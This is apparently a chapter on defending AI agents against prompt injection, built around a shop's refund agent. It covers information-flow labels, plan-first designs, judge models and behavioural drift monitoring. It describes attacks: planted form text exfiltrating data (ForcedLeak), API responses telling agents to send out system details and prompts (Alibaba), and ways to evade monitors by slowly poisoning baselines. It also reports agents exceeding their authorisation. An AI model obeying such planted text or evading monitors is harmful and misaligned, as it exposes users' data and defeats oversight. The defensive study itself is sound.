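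The agent must not be able to widen its own policy. Otherwise, a text that persuades it to refund 2,000 euros could first persuade it to raise the limit, and the check would be no stronger than the prompt. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raised this objection to an earlier version of Progent, in which a model that read untrusted tool results could loosen the rules. Xiang and colleagues also criticise Progent for giving its policy-writing model unrestricted external text. The solver's test prevents the model from widening the rules unnoticed, provided that the approver doesn't accept everything. It doesn't prevent unwanted narrowing, which Progent applies automatically, so a planted text might still get the model to remove permissions that an honest customer's refund needs.

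Organisations often need several layers of policy, such as one from finance, one from the agent's developers and one for the current task. Progent's published algorithm checks them in order of authority and moves to the next layer whenever the higher one has no matching rule. A lower layer can therefore allow more than a higher one does, although Shi and colleagues say it can only reduce what the higher one allows. For example, if finance writes "allow refund when amount ≤ 200", a call for 201 euros doesn't match, and a rule written by a model for the current task could allow the payment. Finance has to write "forbid refund when amount > 200" to make the limit binding on every layer.

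A policy can also become unsafe even if no one edits it. In September 2025 the security firm Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce platform for business agents. According to O'Reilly, Noma's researchers put instructions in the description field of an online enquiry form. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, it sent customer data to an outside address. That address was on the platform's trusted list, but its registration had lapsed and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. A review of changes would have found nothing, because the list had not changed. Entries that refer to outside parties need an expiry date, after which someone confirms who controls the address.

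### A second model as judge

A fixed rule can't determine whether a shop treated a customer unfairly, but a second model could read their correspondence and judge. Xiang and colleagues argue that agents need models for some security decisions. In one of their examples, an agent collecting sales figures finds that the address for invoices no longer works and proposes a replacement. Whether the new address serves the user's task or quietly adds a risky source depends on what the user wanted, so a fixed rule can't easily separate the two cases. Xiang and colleagues accept that using a model this way rules out a complete guarantee of security, but argue that a system would still be valuable if it defeated attacks that take little effort and made the rest harder to carry out.

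O'Reilly's article argues instead that the check must be ordinary code, because a second model has the same weakness as the one it supervises. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also objects to including a model in the trusted computing base. Engineers can, in principle, verify a conventional monitor against a specification, but no specification exists for which actions a model will permit after which events. A system that relies on the model's decisions is therefore only probably secure, and nobody can calculate the probability. Attackers can also combine one text designed to manipulate the agent with another designed to manipulate the judge model. Even without an attacker, Claude Code's automatic reviewer sometimes misjudged what users had authorised.

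Xiang and colleagues would reduce these risks by giving the judge only a narrow question and structured information, such as the plan and the proposed change to it. They also propose that a model write a short program to check each response that comes from outside. For a courier's tracking page, such a program could accept only a valid date from the delivery field and ignore all other text. An instruction planted elsewhere on the page would have no effect, but a false date in the delivery field would pass.

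*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) checks an agent's tool calls in a separate process that the agent can't read or change. Fixed rules decide most cases, a trained classifier handles some of the rest, and a language model with a limited budget judges what remains. Fokou assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and so sent 280 harmful tool calls straight to the checks. They stopped 277 with no false alarms, and all 280 under the strictest settings. Fokou designed both the system and the test, and attackers who adapt to the checks might do better.

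The judge's authority matters as much as its accuracy. If it can only veto calls that the fixed rules already permit, the agent's possible actions are

A(P) ∩ J

where J is the set of calls that the judge accepts. A text that fools the judge can then add to J but not to A(P), so a 2,000-euro refund without approval stays blocked. If the judge could also grant exceptions, one persuasive text might remove the limit. A judge with only a veto therefore doesn't have to be part of the trusted computing base for the 200-euro rule. It would still be part of it for the goodwill rule, where no other check decides whether the treatment was unfair.

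O'Reilly's article recommends limiting the consequences of such judgements by making actions reversible and requiring human review above a threshold. The shop could cap goodwill refunds at 50 euros each and 1,000 euros a day. If the judge wrongly accepted 2% of 500 false claims spread over a month, the shop would lose at most 500 euros. If an attacker found a text that always worked, the loss could reach 1,000 euros a day until someone noticed, and honest customers who applied after the day's budget ran out would have to wait for a colleague.

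## Tracking where information came from

A cap on goodwill refunds limits what a fooled model can cost the shop, and the refund service can compare every call with the shop's records. Neither control identifies whose text influenced the call. Suppose the refund tool accepts any valid card because customers sometimes replace theirs. The agent reads a courier's damage report where a stranger has written that refunds for this order go to a new card. The refund goes to that card because the order exists, the amount is within the limit and the card is valid.

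Secrets can escape in the same way, as when the refund agent combines its lookup and email tools to leak customers' addresses. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that a sandbox controls whether an agent gets access to data, while information-flow control limits what it may do with the data afterwards. The paper examines eleven real attacks on agents, including those on ChatGPT's memory and Claude Code's ping command, and identifies an improper flow of information in all eleven. (The researchers picked the cases, so other attacks may not involve one.)

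### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, works out a label for anything derived from it, and checks the labels before a sensitive action. Software outside the model has to keep and check the labels, because marks inside the context window can fail, as they did with Spotlighting. *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (Cornelißen, 2026) mentions ARTEX, a security-testing framework that marked tool output as untrusted, but the model still ran a command planted in that output.

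Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, wrote the classic rule for trustworthiness in 1977. Let i(x) be the integrity level of x, with higher levels for more trustworthy things. A program s may

read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o)

write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s)

A program that handles payments therefore can't read a stranger's email, and a program at the stranger's level can't write to the payment records. This would rule out the refund agent altogether, since its work consists of reading what strangers write. Biba also described a looser version, in which a program may read anything but sinks to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read:

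i(s) after reading o = min(i(s), i(o))

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the same idea to agents. They work at Microsoft and call their system FIDES. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. If z comes from x and y, its label is the join of theirs, written with the sign ⊔:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

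The join of two labels is the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both, so trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted, and public ⊔ secret = secret. A finer secrecy label lists the people who may read the data, and the join keeps only those on both lists. If one order record can be read by {staff, customer 1} and another by {staff, customer 2}, only staff may read a summary of the two.

FIDES checks two kinds of rule before a tool runs. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are labelled as trusted. It allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read everything in it.

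### A blocked refund

Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted, which suits an assistant that works for its user. The refund agent's user is a stranger asking for money, so the customer's email has to count as untrusted. The cracked kettle then produces this sequence:

| What enters the context window | Its own label | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and handbook passage | Trusted | Trusted |
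| Customer's email about the kettle | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Order record | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Proposed refund of 80 euros | Untrusted, from the context | Untrusted |

The software blocks the refund because it lacks the trusted label that refunds require. An attacker gains nothing by rewording the email, because the check depends only on the email's label. The secrecy labels can also prevent a leak when an honest customer types a neighbour's order number. The neighbour's record has the readers {staff, neighbour}, so nothing derived from it may go to the customer. To enforce this, the shop would have to check replies as well as tool calls, which FIDES doesn't do by default.

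But an honest email has the same label as a dishonest one. The software would now block all 600 refunds that the agent would normally approve. Once the context is untrusted, no amount of trusted material can restore it:

ℓ(context) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

Labels become more restrictive as an agent reads more documents, a problem called label explosion or label creep. If one document in ten is untrusted, an agent that reads ten documents chosen at random has a 65% chance of reading at least one untrusted document (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which makes its context untrusted. After 30 documents the chance is 96%. Lists of permitted readers shrink in a similar way, until the agent can send its work to hardly anyone.

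The rule is this strict because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input a model used, so it is safest to assume that every part influenced every word of the output.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between a privileged model and a quarantined one. *ToolFence* (2026), which tested CaMeL against other defences, sets out the sequence. Suppose an employee of the shop asks an assistant to email the damage report for order 1001 to the address in the courier's letter.

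1. The privileged model reads the employee's request, but not the letter, and writes a short program in a language like Python. The program fetches the letter, extracts an address, fetches the report and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs the address, the quarantined model reads the letter and returns a structured value. This model has no tools.
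4. The interpreter records where each value came from and what may happen to it, and checks this record before each tool call.

If the letter contains an instruction to delete all open orders, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. The letter can still supply a false address, which separating the plan from the data does not prevent. The interpreter therefore records that the address came from the letter and that only the shop and its courier may read the report, so a policy can stop the email if the address belongs to somebody else.

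CaMeL gives up some flexibility because its plan can't depend on what the tools return, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. If the employee writes "do what the courier's letter asks", the privileged model can't plan the work, because it never sees the letter. CaMeL is also much slower than filters or warnings in the prompt, according to *ToolFence*, because it has to write a program, sometimes rewrite it after an error, and call a second model for untrusted text.

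### FIDES: hiding only what would spoil the context

FIDES keeps the usual agent loop instead of fixing a plan in advance. When a tool returns a result, the software compares the result's label with the context's. It adds material directly to the context if doing so wouldn't make the context's label more restrictive. It stores anything else in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.

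The model can use the variable without reading its contents. For example, if a user asks it to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, it has a quarantined model write the summary into a second variable, then passes that variable to the messaging tool. The main model's context stays trusted throughout. Because each argument to the tool keeps its own label, a policy can require a trusted recipient and still allow untrusted text in the message.

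Some tasks can't work this way. An assistant told to complete today's items on a to-do list has to know what the items are. In FIDES, the planning model may open the variable, but the context then becomes untrusted and the software blocks later consequential actions. Alternatively, it can put a question to the quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. Costa and colleagues rank these forms by how much information they can carry:

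yes or no ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A yes-or-no answer can't contain a planted instruction, so a policy can let a consequential action use such an answer even when it comes from an untrusted source.

This would let the refund agent work again. The quarantined model reads the customer's email and outputs only whether the customer reports damage. The order number comes from the customer's login, and the card and the price come from the order system. The email then affects whether the shop pays, but not how much or to whom, so a customer who falsely reports that the kettle is damaged will still get the money.

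FIDES also tracks only direct flows. If an agent sends a public notice only when a secret record contains "yes", anyone who sees the notice learns the answer, even if the notice contains no secret. Costa and colleagues decided against a stricter guarantee because it would rule out almost every publicly visible action after an agent had read a secret. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that uses this kind of indirect flow. The attacker asks an agent to clean up a page that mixes real and invented records about somebody. The agent refuses to delete the real ones, so the attacker learns which records are real.

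### Results on AgentDojo

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo test suite. Attacks succeeded when the policy checks were switched off, so hiding data in variables was not enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without the checks, the extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%.

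Assessments of CaMeL agree more on its security than on how much it reduces usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it eliminates nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, reports that it is substantially more secure than Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or a filter on the available tools. It describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss at up to 30% for defences of this type, including CaMeL and FIDES.

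They also argue that this figure is unfair because it compares an agent that works without any human approval, and fails a task whenever the policy blocks a call, with an undefended agent that in practice should ask a person before every consequential action. They therefore counted approvals as well as completed tasks, and built a successor to FIDES called PRUDENTIA. It gives the planning model the labels and rules that apply, requires it to justify opening a variable, and lets it ask a person to vouch for a piece of data. The software that enforces the rules stays the same. The table gives the AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs.

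| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed for all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals. On the WASP suite, attackers diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. However, the legitimate tasks in WASP were posting a comment and upvoting a post, which did not require the agent to use information from untrusted text.

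The comparison is fair for users who approve each action. But many Claude Code users have set up broad standing permissions instead, and they would notice something closer to the full loss of up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that a person will stop any harmful call that reaches them, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to reject the dangerous command. The first column of results doesn't depend on this assumption, because no person is involved.

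Another way to contain label explosion is to estimate which inputs influenced a call and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) did this with an agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B and removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels. A rule like FIDES's blocked all 34 attack calls. But the method had a per-episode miss rate of 3.9%, so it provides an estimate rather than a guarantee, and an attacker could search for influences that it misses.

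It is also unclear how much of the protection on AgentDojo comes from labels. *SPA* (2026) is a plan-first design for agents that reuse results from earlier requests. With its flow control switched off, attacks succeeded in only 0.4% of runs, although it completed just 53.0% of ordinary tasks. Attacks were possibly this rare because most of AgentDojo's attacks ask for an extra action, which an agent with a fixed plan won't take. A test with more attacks on single arguments, such as the card in the courier's report, would better show what labels add.

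### Who may make exceptions

Labels only become more restrictive as data combines, so a useful system needs controlled exceptions. Endorsement changes a label from untrusted to trusted, and declassification makes secret data available to more people. When FIDES accepts a yes-or-no answer, that is an endorsement the policy's writer granted in advance.

PRUDENTIA lets the user endorse data during a task. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email listing ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. By endorsing the email, the user makes one decision instead of approving ten actions separately. But if the email contains an eleventh task in invisible text, the endorsement authorises that too. To catch it, the user would need to see the complete text and its origin. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of a screen for this to future work.

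They deliberately left out a similar command for declassification, because whether a secret may go out usually depends on the recipient and the situation. Instead, a person approves the particular message. They allow a message to leave if every recipient may read its contents or if the agent decided to send it in a trusted context. An employee can therefore tell the assistant to send a confidential report to an outside lawyer, but a sentence in somebody's email can't make the assistant send it.

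FLOWSEAL, Shim and colleagues' defence, labels each sensitive record with its owner and includes a way to obtain that person's consent. A program outside the model checks every attempt to write or share. Where necessary, a separate model compares the proposed output with the protected records, without seeing the conversation with the attacker. Across eight attacks, 0% to 3.3% of the protected items leaked. Shim and colleagues' three new attacks had extracted 43.8% to 75.6% from an agent whose consent procedure existed only in its prompt. FLOWSEAL completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. These tests didn't use AgentDojo and excluded prompt injection, so the figures can't be compared with those for FIDES.

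In general, whoever is accountable for the result should decide whether to make an exception. Finance can decide that a yes-or-no answer about damage is good enough for refunds up to 200 euros, and a colleague can endorse a single claim. Customers can't endorse their own emails, although PRUDENTIA would let them because it assumes that the user is honest. A customer can consent to releasing their own address but not a neighbour's. The model may request an exception or a change to its policy, but it must not grant either.

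### Alibaba Cloud's instructions to agents

A label records where data came from, but somebody has to decide in advance how far to trust each origin. The altered handbook with its 300-day deadline would count as trusted because it is in the shop's own database. Even when the origin is authentic, the data can contain instructions that an agent should not obey.

At the start of December 2026, a developer had been using an AI agent for about an hour to query Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud provider, through its official command-line tool when several services stopped giving normal answers. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that some calls returned 7,153 bytes of English text addressed to the agent. The text requested the computer's login name and public IP address, the email address attached to the developer's code changes, and the location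 of the project's code. It also requested the agent's model, task, operating instructions and tools. Cornelißen adds that the text contained a threat to refuse the request and an offer of access to further requests in return for the data, which the agent was to send to an address on Alibaba's domain.

The developer sent nothing and repeated the requests with a separate program. The server presented a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain, and the text appeared only when a request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. This suggests the text came from the real service rather than a tampered tool or an intruder on the network. But the checks were run on one person's computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result.

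On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud's customer service explained on the Chinese platform Weibo that frequent calls by a user's AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse measure. The measure blocked the calls and returned the prompt in order to tell suspicious automation from ordinary use. The company said that it would use the data only for security, and that in future it would take such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use and would no longer send them as prompts.

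Cornelißen notes that this explanation doesn't account for the developer's finding that a single request with the right identifying string was enough, even without an access key. The earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace, but nobody has established that. It is also unknown whether any agent sent the data. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any or confirmed that the change is in place. James Kettle, a researcher at the security firm PortSwigger, had published a nearly identical text about 40 minutes before the developer's calls began to fail. Another organisation's website had sent that text to his AI testing tool. Any connection between the two incidents is unconfirmed.

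The certificate proved who sent the text, as Rajagopalan and Rao's signatures do for prompts, but not that an agent should act on it. If the developer had labelled everything from Alibaba's domain as trusted, the context would have stayed trusted and the integrity check would have let the agent comply. A list of permitted destinations would not have helped, because the data was to go back to the same domain. A secrecy label naming the developer as the only reader of the agent's instructions would have stopped the transfer under a rule that requires both the integrity and secrecy checks to pass, but not under PRUDENTIA's rule, which requires only a trusted context.

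Trusting Alibaba Cloud more narrowly would have been safer. It is the authority on which databases the developer rents and what they cost, so an agent can accept those values and treat everything else it returns, including error messages, as untrusted.

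## Behavioural baselines and the detection of change

Information-flow labels do not detect an intruder changing the claims deadline in the shop's handbook from 30 days to 300. If nobody compares the handbook with an approved copy, the first visible sign may be that the agent approves claims it used to refuse. The shop will notice this only if it knows how the agent behaved before.

### What a baseline records

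For the refund agent, a behavioural baseline could cover its answers to a fixed set of invented claims, the share of real claims it approves, the order in which it calls its tools, and the records and email addresses those calls involve. Each of these measures misses some attacks on its own. With the false deadline, the agent approves more claims, but it still looks up the order, issues the refund and sends an email, so its sequence of calls looks normal. An attacker who gets the agent to send out other customers' addresses changes which records it reads, but perhaps not how many claims it approves.

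The baseline also has to show how much the agent varies when nothing has changed. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of the March and June 2023 ChatGPT models, in which the two versions contradicted themselves 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. A shop can measure this variation by repeating requests, as *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) did 20 or 30 times per prompt with two unchanged models.

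### How many decisions a comparison needs

Suppose the agent's approval rate is p₁ in one period and p₂ in the next. To detect the difference, the shop needs roughly this many decisions in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the rate has not changed (5% significance), and 0.84 gives the shop an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (80% power).

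| Change in the approval rate | Decisions needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | About 350 |
| 60% to 66% | About 1,000 |
| 60% to 61% | About 37,500 |
| 60% to 60.1% | About 3.8 million |

Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a change one tenth as large takes about 100 times as many decisions. The last row corresponds to an attack that affects one claim in a thousand, such as a hidden rule that favours one customer number. Such an attack moves the overall rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. To detect it, a shop with 1,000 claims a month would need more than 300 years of data on each side of the change.

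Totals therefore miss targeted attacks, and the shop has to examine smaller groups of claims. If the agent normally refuses nearly every claim made after day 30, ten approvals in that group are suspicious, even though they would hardly affect the total. But small groups can also look suspicious by chance. At an approval rate of 60%, a customer with ten claims has a 0.6% chance of getting all ten approved, so about six in every 1,000 such customers will have a perfect record.

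Kaplan found a similar problem with fixed test questions. He trained models on harmful advice to change them. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits didn't change, even though two of them, acceptance of human oversight and restraint in seeking resources, had clearly shifted.

### Why most alarms can be false

An organisation that runs many agents may have to check far more actions than the shop does. Suppose its agents carry out a million actions a day, ten of them malicious. A detector flags 99% of malicious actions and only 0.1% of harmless ones. It then raises about ten true alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give the general formula for the share of alarms that are true:

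precision = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

- t is the share of malicious actions that the detector flags.
- f is the share of harmless actions that it flags.
- π is the share of all actions that are malicious.

The precision in this case is about 1%, meaning that only about one alarm in 100 is true. If an analyst needs five minutes per alarm, reviewing one day's alarms takes 84 hours. Catching every malicious action instead of 99% would barely raise the precision. To make half the alarms true, the organisation would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 100,000.

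Detectors for agents are far from that rate. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that quietly fail at simulated customer-service tasks. This is a different problem from an attack, but the same arithmetic applies. They built a baseline from successful runs only and scored new runs by their distance from it. With the alarm set to flag 10% of good runs, their combined detector caught 63% of the failures. If 5% of runs fail in practice, a quarter of its alarms would be correct, and if 1% fail, only 6% would be. They recommend using such a detector to choose which runs people review first.

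### Baselines of tool calls

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built baselines from the tool calls of two agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that submits purchase requests. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces, each containing the sequence of calls in one task. Their program works out from the normal traces which tools follow which, and splits these traces into short units. A language model then summarises the conditions for each unit, such as knee pain before a referral to orthopaedics. A new trace raises an alarm if the order of its calls doesn't fit the pattern or its content doesn't fit the conditions.

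With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the program caught 289 of the 300 abnormal traces from the hospital agent. Without the baseline, the same model caught 233. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that about 3% of normal traces raised a false alarm. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, more than a third did. In a separate test at a technology company, the program caught 132 of 140 altered sequences, including one in which the agent wrote its report before checking the code.

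The learned conditions might reveal the altered handbook, although the refund agent's order of calls would not. If every refund in the baseline came within 30 days of delivery, a refund on day 200 would stand out, but so would the first late refunds after the shop itself extended the deadline.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) found that the content of tool calls was more useful for detecting attacks than their pattern. Zavrak trained detectors on labelled examples from 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions. A detector that used only the tools' names, the length of their responses and a code for the arguments ranked an attacked session as more suspicious than a normal one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors that used the text of the arguments and responses did so 89% to 97.5% of the time. The best caught 93% of attacked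 sessions and raised false alarms on 7% of normal ones.

Attacks that changed only a call's arguments were the hardest to find. Replacing the card number in a refund would be one example. One detector caught 37% of these attacks, compared with 87% of those that changed both arguments and responses. Zavrak found that when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the detector that did not use text scored 90% instead of 64%, because it had learned to recognise the tasks. Even the better results may be too favourable. All the attacked sessions came from one model and the normal ones from eight, so a detector could have learned to recognise that model's style rather than the attacks.

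Other trace monitors with few false alarms can also miss most failures. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), a monitor for coding agents caught 11.3% of failed runs with no false alarms in the test. *CatchBench* (2026) tested runs in which one step relied on outdated information. At a false-alarm rate of 6%, its monitors caught 6% or 12% of the faulty runs, depending on the measure, and the 6% result is no better than chance. This suggests that false information in a handbook may be hard to detect from the agent's steps alone.

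### Whether the model is still the same

The shop rents its model, so the provider can change it without telling anyone. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats detecting such a change as a two-sample test. The customer collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the rented service, then calculates whether both sets could plausibly come from the same source. The study applied the test to nine commercial providers of four Llama models.

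Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made such tests much cheaper by using the probabilities that some services return along with their text. They send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and repeat this several times. For each of the m tokens that the service lists as likely replies, they average the logarithm of its probability in the earlier samples (aᵢ) and in the later ones (bᵢ). The test statistic is

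S = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

To test whether S is unusually large, the method repeatedly shuffles all the samples into two random groups and recalculates S each time. If few of the shuffled values are as large as the original, the service has probably changed. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

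Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights, whose users might expect more stability. The 19 services from OpenAI showed none. Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not answer and two declined to give details. The method also requires services to return probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter did.

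Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, need only the text of the answers. They audit resellers, which could secretly replace an expensive model with a cheap one. Five short prompts ask the model to pick from a list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have favourites, so the counts work as a fingerprint. For each prompt, the auditor compares the reseller's counts with 1,000 stored answers from the genuine model:

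χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The expected counts are calculated as if both sets came from the same model. A large χ² is evidence that they didn't. Another formula combines the evidence from the five prompts.

The researchers tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 current models with another. For the four models whose costs they analysed, an audit of 250 requests gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents.

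The fingerprint can also change when the model doesn't. Miao and colleagues gave four models different system prompts and settings. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after a large change, such as a new persona. Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually failed too, but passed every audit under some of the large changes. An audit may therefore reveal an edited system prompt, but it can also miss one, and a failure doesn't identify the cause. A dishonest reseller could also recognise the five prompts and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers another way to evade detection, which is to replace the model for only a fraction of requests.

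### Drift without an attacker

Evidence on how deployed agents change over time is thin. Kaplan cites a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The study measured a deployed model, but not an agent working for a company.

Long sessions can change behaviour even if the model stays the same. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models from ten organisations moved away from their usual assistant manner during long coding sessions, and that condensing the session's history did not reliably restore it. The comparison between models rests on one representative session, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how common it is. A team whose baseline comes from short conversations could still mistake this change in a long one for an attack.

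*Agent Drift* (2026) reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, but this figure comes from a simulation of 847 workflows and is not evidence of how quickly real agents drift.

Some unwanted behaviour is steady from the start. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents exceeded their authorisation in multi-step tasks, over four runs of the tests. Each model's overall rate hardly varied between runs. In tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. A baseline recorded from such an agent would include the overstepping as normal, so later comparisons against it would not flag the behaviour.

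### Finding the cause

An alarm shows only that something has changed. The cause could be an attacker, the model's provider or outside conditions, and the shop can narrow it down by combining several checks.

| What happened | Approval rate on real claims | Answers to fixed test claims | Test of the model alone | Prompt and handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder extended the deadline | Rises | Change near the deadline | No change | Differ from the approved copies |
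| Staff extended the deadline | Rises | Change near the deadline | No change | Match the new approved copies |
| The provider updated the model | May rise or fall | May change | Probably changes | Match |
| A batch of kettles arrived cracked | Rises | No change | No change | Match |
| Customers put instructions in their messages | Rises | No change | No change | Match |

The last two rows look the same, so somebody has to read the claims. Cracked kettles would produce many similar claims about one product, while planted instructions would appear in the logged messages. The pattern in the third row can also come from an attack, because an intruder at the provider could have changed the model. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok on X. xAI blamed two on employees and one on a faulty update, but users could not have used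 the replies to tell these causes apart.

### Attacks on the baseline

An attacker who can influence the baseline can make an attack look normal. Suppose the shop compares each week's approval rate with the previous week's, and an attacker extends the deadline by a few days at a time, raising the rate by half a point a week. With 1,000 claims a week, chance typically moves the difference by about two points, so no single week looks odd. After 20 weeks the rate has risen ten points to 70%, a change that a comparison with the first week would reveal.

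Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested this kind of attack on a monitor for AI providers. The monitor looks for groups of accounts working together to copy a model by collecting its answers. Khilar inserted simulated campaigns into real chat data. When a campaign grew slowly during the eight weeks from which the monitor learned its alarm level, the detection rate fell from 95% to 12%. On 17 later weeks of data not used in the design, the detection rates of three detectors fell from 98% to 32%, 89% to zero and 80% to 2%.

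The alarm level in that later test was the score that only 1% of past periods had exceeded. Once the campaign was present in more than 1% of those periods, the campaign's scores determined the level. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of the baseline beside the one that updates, and checking whether the alarm level is drifting.

A monitor that uses a frozen copy can still miss attacks. *ConfGuard* (2026) tested a monitor for an agent that plans machine maintenance. The monitor compares predictions of how long a machine will last with its own record of earlier predictions. It caught every attacker who didn't try to hide, and did so before any harm occurred, but it caught none who kept each false prediction within the range it accepted. These hidden attackers were idealised and probably had more freedom than real ones would, though having to stay within that range reduced what they could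 achieve.

A baseline recorded after a break-in is wrong. If someone changes the handbook before the shop first measures the agent, an approval rate of 70% becomes normal. *AgentWard* places the approval of an agent's configuration, plugins and permissions before its first use, because all later checks build on what the organisation accepts then. The shop could also have a colleague decide a random sample of the first claims independently of the agent.

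Accidental errors in the record may matter less than deliberate ones. Naagarajan and Streif mixed failed runs into their set of good ones until the failed runs made up 30% of it. The detector that read the model's internal activity remained as accurate as before, but the one that compared texts became noticeably less accurate. They did not choose the failed runs to mislead the detector, as an attacker would.

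An employee who can raise the alarm level from 64% to 75% can avoid detection without altering the data. Companies that monitor their staff for insider threats have long faced this problem. The fraud team should need a second person's approval to change the level, and the system should log the change. The team may have an innocent reason to raise it, since people who receive hundreds of false alarms want fewer. An attacker can exploit that by triggering harmless alarms until the team raises the level.

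### Fixed test claims, protected logs and new recordings

The shop can test its rules directly with canary claims, invented claims with known right answers. One might report damage on day 29, another on day 31, and a third might contain a neighbour's order number. The shop sends them through the complete agent every day, with payments switched off. If someone extends the deadline to 300 days, the agent should start approving the day-31 claim within a run or two, while the same edit might not be detectable in the approval rate until the agent has handled hundreds of real claims.

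Canaries detect only the changes they cover. They also need to stay secret, because an intruder who knows them can preserve the expected answers while changing other behaviour. Models may also respond differently to prompts that resemble tests than they do in ordinary use.

Kaplan's method for checking a set of test questions would also work for canaries. The shop first runs the canaries twice on an unchanged agent to see how large a difference arises by chance. It then makes known changes to a test copy, such as a deadline of 35 days, and finds the smallest change that the canaries detect. The shop should also state what it could miss when the result is "no change". If the agent wrongly approves none of 100 canary claims, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

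A behavioural baseline has to be measured with the same settings as in real use. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and gradually increased the share that was harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its test answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers worsened steadily as the share rose. A shop that reduces reasoning to save money therefore needs a new baseline, even if it keeps the same model.

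All of this depends on logs that the agent and its attackers can't rewrite. For every decision, the shop should record the versions of the model, prompt and handbook, the retrieved passages, the tool calls and the result. The software can add a hash of the previous entry to each new one, so that deleting or changing an entry breaks the chain. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the shop also needs to regularly store the latest hash somewhere else.

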